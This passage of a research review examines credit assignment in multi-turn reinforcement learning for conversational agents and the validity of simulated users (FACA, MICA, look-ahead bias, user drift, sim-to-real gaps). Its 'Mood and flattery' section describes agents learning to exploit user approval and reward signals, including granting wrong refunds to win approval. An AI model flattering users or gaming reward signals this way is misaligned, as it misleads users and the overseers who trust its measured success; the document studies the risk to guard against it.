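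None of this removes luck from the final outcome, which every segment still receives in full. The user's reaction adds a second signal that is also affected by luck. If seven of eight users react positively to the opening segment and the eighth changes their mind for an unrelated reason, the opening segment in the eighth conversation gets a penalty of roughly 1.2 and the others gain about 0.2 each. At the opening, these accidents average out. Later segments follow different histories, so a user who is easy to please can make all the later replies in one conversation look good. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that matching segments by turn number may compare different stages of a task.

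The training records suggest how much of the signal is accidental. Users asked for explanations after 5.3% of segments in the first 40 training steps and 3.1% in the last 40, which is consistent with the agent becoming clearer. They changed their minds after about 2% of segments throughout, as expected if this had little to do with the agent. By the end, these changes of mind made up more than a quarter of the negative reactions.

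FACA still raised average success when Zhao and colleagues tested it on nine sets of customer service tasks from the τ-bench family, with three training runs per method and model size. Compared with training on outcomes alone, success rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the one with 14 billion. Most of the improvement came from the two Telecom sets. Across the other seven, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger one.

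In Telecom, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so the next message often shows whether an instruction worked. In airline or retail tasks, more of the progress happens in databases that the customer can't see. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known. The gain is more impressive because neither method trained on Telecom tasks.

A further experiment with the smaller model tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered. Each row shows one training run.

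| Reaction credit | Success, all nine sets | Success, Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Standard FACA | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| One fifth of the usual weight | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| Moved by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Positive or negative at random | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Randomizing the reactions eliminated the Telecom gain, so extra variation between turns can't explain it. The reactions must have carried useful information about the preceding segments. Luck could still have affected them a good deal, as long as its effect was small enough to average out.

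### Measuring progress instead of reactions

Emotional support conversations may have no final fact to check. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; code under the name MAPO) uses a language model to judge how much each reply helps a simulated user. The judge tracks three kinds of need for empathy, and the user's state is a point whose distance from zero measures how much support is still missing. A reply's immediate reward is how much it reduces that distance. MICA combines this reward with a slightly discounted sum of later reductions to give credit for delayed effects.

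Using the change in distance stops a reply from getting credit for progress that came before it. The total of later reductions still includes luck from the rest of the conversation, and MICA compares these totals at the same turn number even when the histories differ, which can also create a bias. Without discounting, the reductions from one turn to the end add up to the distance before that turn minus the final distance. If two conversations both end at zero but stand at distances of 2 and 8 before the fifth turn, their totals are 2 and 8, and the fifth reply in the second conversation looks better only because that conversation had gone worse until then.

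MICA nevertheless raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on a benchmark built around the same kind of judgment, compared with 28.2 for GRPO. GRPO used the same rewards but added them up over the conversation, so MICA's advantage over it came from how MICA distributed them. A simpler method that used only immediate rewards reached 50.3, which suggests that delayed credit accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. Scores on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional understanding, rose only from 54.5 to 55.8.

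Turn-level rewards can also distract training from the final goal. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent with rules about repetition, length and tone at every turn, and rewards for sales and compliance at the end. When they merged the two kinds of reward, some training runs improved compliance quickly and then became unstable. They then normalized the two signals separately before adding them. This system reached a simulated sales rate of 24.4%, compared with 22.9% for GRPO, though it reached 24.1% even without separate normalization. The credit for sales is the final reward minus V at each turn, so it still includes all the luck from that turn onward.

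### Mood and flattery

A user's reaction depends partly on mood, so a user may object to a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Moods unrelated to the agent's replies mostly add noise, but approval that the agent can win by pleasing people is a more serious problem, because training would teach the agent to please them.

Zhao and colleagues reply that their labels describe progress and friction, not how the user feels. They limit the weight on reactions to 0.5 to keep the verified outcome as the main goal, and say that this reduces the risk of the agent exploiting the signal but does not eliminate it. They also concede that the labels can reward unnecessary questions and penalize correct refusals.

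The limit works when the outcome clearly shows which reply was right. Suppose the agent correctly refuses a refund in half of a group's conversations and succeeds, but the users object. In the other half, it grants the refund and fails, but the users approve. Refusing gets +1 for the outcome and −0.5 for the reaction, so the agent still learns to refuse. If all the conversations fail for some other reason, the outcome gives no signal, and the agent learns to grant refunds from the reactions alone. In FACA's training, 39% of groups had identical outcomes for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

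Luck makes the limit less protective even when outcomes differ, because individual outcome credits can be large while the average difference between replies is small. In the example with patient and impatient users, asking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. At a weight of 0.5, and with success and approval rates both near 50%, answering at once would still earn more credit on average if its approval rate were more than about 20 points higher.

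During FACA's training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%. Verified success also rose, which shows that the increase wasn't only due to flattery. The simulated user was also hard to flatter, because it was instructed to stay faithful to its goal, agree with the right proposal and push back on a wrong one. Many real customers can't tell which proposal is right. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which trained on reactions from a live service and found that optimizing too hard for them led the model to exploit the signal.

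The risk is probably greater in emotional support, where a judge's rating of the user's progress replaces the verified outcome. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with three different judges, which makes it less likely that their model had learned one judge's quirks. But flattery could still explain the results, because all three judges could give high scores to the same comforting but unhelpful reply. A better test would include users who want agreement with a harmful plan and measure whether training makes the model more likely to agree.

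## Whether simulated users give valid comparisons

Branching and shared random draws rely on simulated users, so the proof that branching is unbiased applies to conversations with the simulator, not with real people. Simulator errors that raise or lower both branches' scores equally cancel in the comparison, but errors that depend on the model's reply don't. Simulators can make this second kind of error in several ways.

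### Labels taken from finished conversations

Evaluators often want a particular kind of simulated user, such as a frustrated one trying to book a flight. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Researchers collect conversations between real users and an existing agent, and a language model reads each complete conversation and labels it. They then train the simulator to write the user's messages given that label. To test a new agent, they choose a label and have the simulator talk to the agent.

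A label such as "easily frustrated" partly reflects what the old agent did. If that agent gave useless answers, the label may describe people whom a better agent would have satisfied. The simulated user then gets annoyed with the new agent however well it performs. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label reveals to the simulator how the conversation will end.

In their example, an agent recommends one of two items. Users buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase, and each conversation's label records whether it did. A new agent that always recommends the first item has a true success rate of 80%, but its simulated rate is still 50% because half of the simulated users have the label "buys" before the agent says anything.

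Branching doesn't correct this simulator's error. A user with the label "buys" buys in both branches, and a user with the other label leaves in both, so the measured difference between the items is zero instead of 0.6. The same error would occur in the earlier example about missing details, where 80% of users supply them after a question and 30% after an immediate answer. If the old model asked half the time, 55% of its users gave details. A simulator trained with that label would have 55% of users give details after either opening, and both openings would succeed 47.5% of the time. Fixing the label in the simulated user makes the same mistake as adjusting for a mediator.

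Tennenholtz and colleagues give a general formula for the error. The simulator produces a conversation τ too often or too rarely by a factor of

P_sim(τ) / P(τ) = E[∏ₜ P_old(z | sₜ) / P_old(z | sₜ, aₜ)],

where z is the label, P_old refers to conversations with the old agent, and the expectation covers the labels that τ might receive. Every fraction equals 1 if the agent's replies carry no information about the label. For a conversation in which the agent recommends the better item and the user buys it, the factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

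Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced this fault on purpose. They rewrote user profiles so that dissatisfaction with the original agent became a lasting trait, then used the simulated users to rank agents. Agreement with a ranking based on real users' reactions fell by 0.06 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1. This drop was small, but larger than the 0.04 drop from telling simulated users to favor a particular agent. Three earlier sets of tests for simulators did not detect the favoritism, which is the kind of error that spoils a comparison.

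### Errors that grow with each turn

An evaluator could try to correct the simulated conversations by weighting each one according to how likely its user messages would be among real conversations with the new agent and the same label. The weight is a product of one ratio per turn. A second theorem shows that if each ratio has variance at least η, the variance of the weights after T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1, a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of turns.

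Tennenholtz and colleagues imagine users who make request A or request B with equal probability. With the old agent, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time, so two thirds of the successful conversations start with A. With a stricter new agent, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 10%, so the share starting with A rises to five sixths. Dividing the new shares by the old gives ratios of 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. If the ratio at every turn varied this much, the variance of the weights would be at least 0.8 after five turns and 9.5 after twenty, and a few conversations would dominate the result.

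The theorem shows that the simulated conversations get further from the right distribution as they go on. It is about the weights, so it doesn't directly show that an unweighted success rate becomes noisier. Changing the agent doesn't always have this effect, although Tennenholtz and colleagues say it does. If the new agent had halved both success rates, two thirds of the successes would still have started with A, and both ratios would have been 1.

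### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or familiarity with computers. The agent can't have influenced them, so the factor in the formula is 1. But researchers who infer such traits from finished transcripts may reintroduce the bias. Tennenholtz and colleagues inferred their "cognitive profiles" from complete conversations.

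Another fix replaces the single label with a state that changes from turn to turn. Before writing each message, the simulator generates the user's current mood, mental load and intention, using only the conversation so far. An evaluator can steer this kind of user by setting a starting mood and a rule for how the user's patience changes in response to the agent, instead of setting the outcome.

The last repair keeps the overall label but also gives the simulator the agent's system prompt, the instructions that define the agent's behaviour. The simulator can then learn that the same label goes with different messages under different agents. This isn't guaranteed to work for agents unlike those in the training data.

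Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the repairs on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and on a new set of conversations about buying shoes. In WildChat, people wrote an average of 4.31 messages per conversation. A simulator trained with summaries of whole conversations wrote 7.37, and one trained with turn-by-turn states wrote 4.78. The researchers conclude that the states resolve the distortions, but their figures support this mainly for length. People refined a request step by step in 48.4% of conversations, compared with 28.7% for the summary simulator and 30.2% for the state simulator. The state simulator also left fewer tasks unresolved than people did (76.8% against 85.4%), while the summary simulator was close to the human figure (83.2%).

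The shoe conversations tested what happens when the agent changes. The simulators learned from conversations with some shopping assistants and then talked to four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and a simulator that combined turn-by-turn states with the assistant's system prompt wrote 11.8. Across all four assistants, the variance in how much the standard simulator wrote was 1.8 times the human variance in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those with six or more turns, though the 7.2 is very uncertain (95% interval 1.2 to 16.3). The combined simulator's variance stayed between 0.99 and 1.07 times the human variance.

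Another test compared the four assistants by how often users became frustrated with them, using 500 simulated conversations for each combination of assistant and user type.

| Assistant | Real users | Simulated, label "ends frustrated" | Simulated, average patience | Simulated, low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
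| Distracted rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the outcome label, the assistant that frustrated the fewest real people looks slightly worse than the rest. Simulated users with average patience produce nearly the same ranking as real people, and the one swap is well within the margin of error. The results in the low-patience column are plausible, but the study had no group of impatient people to compare them with.

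### When the reply changes who the user is

Fixing a simulated user's traits beforehand works only if they stay fixed during the conversation. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person open, and the language model fills in the rest as it goes. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches, one who talks about exercise in technical terms and one who keeps it general. The simulated man may turn into a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active person with the second, which they call user drift. This happens because people who have technical conversations about training tend to be athletes in the text that language models learn from, and the simulator reproduces that association. Although the experimenter assigned the coaches, the two groups of users differ as they might in an observational study, which confounds the comparison.

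A modest drift in which users the simulator plays can reverse a result. In the example with patient and impatient users, asking a clarifying question succeeds 10 percentage points more often than answering immediately when half the users are patient. If the simulator played a patient user 40% of the time after a question and 60% of the time after an immediate answer, asking would succeed in 53% of conversations and answering in 57%. The same drift in the other direction would raise the apparent benefit of asking to 24 points.

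A good question may really make people more patient, so a change in the user is not always drift. Lin and colleagues therefore look at facts that no reply could change, such as the user's race, which they call negative control outcomes. If simulated users report different races after talking to different agents, the simulator has changed who the users are.

The agent test used simulated users who wanted a book or a film and were described only by age and sex. An agent discussed one title positively or negatively for several turns, and the user then said how likely they were to read or watch it. In separate copies of the conversation, the user answered questions about their race, citizenship, political views and whether they had already heard of the title. For most models, the test used 100 users and ran 30 trials of each condition per user.

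Lin and colleagues measured drift as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two conditions' answer frequencies. They found substantial drift in most models, but two of the weaker ones showed very little in the film test. Even without drift, chance would raise this measure to an average of about 0.10 on an evenly split yes-or-no question with 30 trials per condition, and about 0.25 with the five trials they could afford for Gemini 3 Flash. Comparing two batches from the same condition would show how much to subtract.

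To reduce drift, they ask the simulated users in both conditions for more details about themselves. They add one randomly chosen answer to the persona in both conditions and rerun the experiment, repeating this until the measured drift is small. In many cases, the drift fell and the estimated effect of the agent stabilized after a few rounds. But for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the drift in the agent tests barely changed. In a related survey experiment, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased the drift in some models. Questions about the topic being tested, such as reading habits in the book test, worked better.

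A stable estimate can still be wrong, and the experiment had no human results to check it against. Drift may be smaller in training, because two replies that a trainer would normally compare differ much less than praise and criticism of a book. Branching late in a conversation should also reduce drift, because the shared history already contains a good deal of information about the user.

### Simulated and human customers

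Even a simulated user that keeps a consistent persona may not behave like a human. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept one customer service agent, built on GPT-4o, and changed only the language model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake a gap of nearly 9 points for a difference between the agents.

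People from four countries then did 18 of the tasks with the same agent. The tasks were divided equally among six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated attempts had succeeded. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%, and participants in the United States reached 45.2%. These averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. People succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks where every simulated attempt had failed, but in only 39.0% of those where three of five had succeeded.

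Some of this pattern would appear even if people and simulators behaved identically, because five attempts are a noisy measure of a task's difficulty. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new attempt would succeed about 14% of the time on tasks with no successes in five attempts, and about 57% of the time on tasks with three. The human figures still differ considerably from these.

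The results also varied between groups. The last column is the average distance between the success rates of people and simulated users across the six levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Distance from simulated users, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
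| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries weren't significant. A simulator that mostly resembles one group can mislead a trainer if the better reply for that group is worse for another.

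Human and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Training on simulated failures may therefore give a model little practice at recovering from the misunderstandings that real customers cause. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, similarly found that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents.

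These studies mostly concern absolute levels of success. Seshadri and colleagues used one agent throughout, so their results can't show whether simulated users would have ranked two agents correctly. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a simulator whose error does depend on the agent. The simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. The repetition helped because the simulator lost track of its own earlier attempts. A trainer comparing the two styles would credit the second with a 30-point gain, but the gain would be smaller with a person whose memory was better than the simulator's.

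Checking that several simulators agree is not a sufficient precaution, since they may agree because they share an error (*Wrong Together*, 2026).

### Branching on the user's replies

A simulated user can also help show what could go wrong. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* describes a system for this called DIVERT, which keeps the model's reply and changes what the user says next. The methods described earlier branch on the model's reply instead.

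DIVERT first runs some complete conversations and saves the full state, including databases and tools, before every user message. A language model picks the user message whose replacement seems most likely to change what the agent does. The model then writes three alternatives that should keep the user's purpose, and DIVERT continues the conversation from the one least similar to the original message.

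With an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B, running eight complete conversations and four branches per task produced 16.2 failed conversations per 100,000 tokens the agent wrote, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks, compared with 13.6 for twelve complete conversations. Branching also raised the number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81. On the airline tasks, two conversations and four branches per task used about 1.0 million tokens and exposed failures in 43 tasks, while six complete conversations used about 1.1 million and exposed failures in 40. The gain was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where adding four branches to eight conversations raised the airline figure from 12.8 to 13.5 failures per 100,000 tokens.

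A branch needs about 20% fewer agent tokens than a complete conversation because it reuses the start of an existing one. The choice of user reply also matters. When DIVERT returned to the chosen points but let the simulated user continue normally, it found 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, in only 75 tasks.

The simulated user may have caused some of these failures. On the airline tasks, a language model judged that 25.3% of the new messages did not pursue the task's purpose. The rate for the original messages was 28.1%, so DIVERT didn't make the problem worse. Still, a developer should read the failures before trying to fix the agent.

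DIVERT is designed to pick unusual user replies, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the agent fails, and its branches can't supply Q. A developer could use branches to measure luck at a given point by having the simulator draw several ordinary replies there instead and continuing the conversation several times from each.

### What to hold fixed, and how to check the result

A trainer can safely hold fixed across branches only the traits that were settled before the first reply being compared, such as the user's goal, the facts of their situation, what they already know, their language and their usual level of patience. The rule for how patience changes can also stay the same, but the user's patience during the conversation must be free to respond to the replies. The final mood, the number of messages and whether the user eventually gives the missing details must also be free to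 vary, because the reply may affect them.

A trainer can take the simulated user's traits from customer records or from what the user wrote before the agent's first reply, but should be wary of profiles that summarize a whole conversation. Writing out the relevant details before branching and giving both branches the same ones makes drift less likely. Asking both copies of the user about facts that the reply can't have changed would catch some of the remaining drift.

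None of this shows that real people would respond in the same way. To check this, a developer has to randomly assign real users to one of two replies, run the same comparison in the simulator and see whether the two differences match. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a shopping site, using a real experiment that had compared two ways of ranking products. Its simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in how often people clicked, while other simulators ranged from 0.4% to 215%. All eight got the direction right, but the one at 0.4% would have led a developer to think that the choice of ranking hardly mattered. The test also covered only one pair of ranking methods, so it doesn't show whether a simulator would get other comparisons right.

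Such a check takes many people. In the example with patient and impatient users, measuring the benefit of asking to within 0.05 would require about 750 users per opening, and the result would still only place a true benefit of 0.10 between 0.05 and 0.15. A developer with fewer users could test many pairs of replies less precisely and check whether the simulator ranks their effects correctly. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) suggests this weaker standard for simulated online communities. The pairs should include some where the real difference is close to zero, since a simulator that exaggerates every effect could otherwise pass. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models overestimate effects in social science experiments, even though their predictions correlate strongly with the human results.

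For later turns, the developer can randomize the assistant's reply at one point in real conversations and compare the average effect with the average effect in simulated branches from the same histories. Agreement would support using the branches for training, where errors on individual histories can average out, but it wouldn't show that any particular branch was right.

The test should also cover replies that the old model rarely gave. *ConvApparel* (2026) warns that a simulator can match the conversations it learned from and still fail with a different agent. It therefore checks whether simulated users, like real ones, become more frustrated and critical when a bad agent replaces a good one. Training creates the same problem because it moves the model toward replies that work well on the simulator. A developer would need to repeat the comparison with real users as the model changes, focusing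 on the replies that training has made more common.
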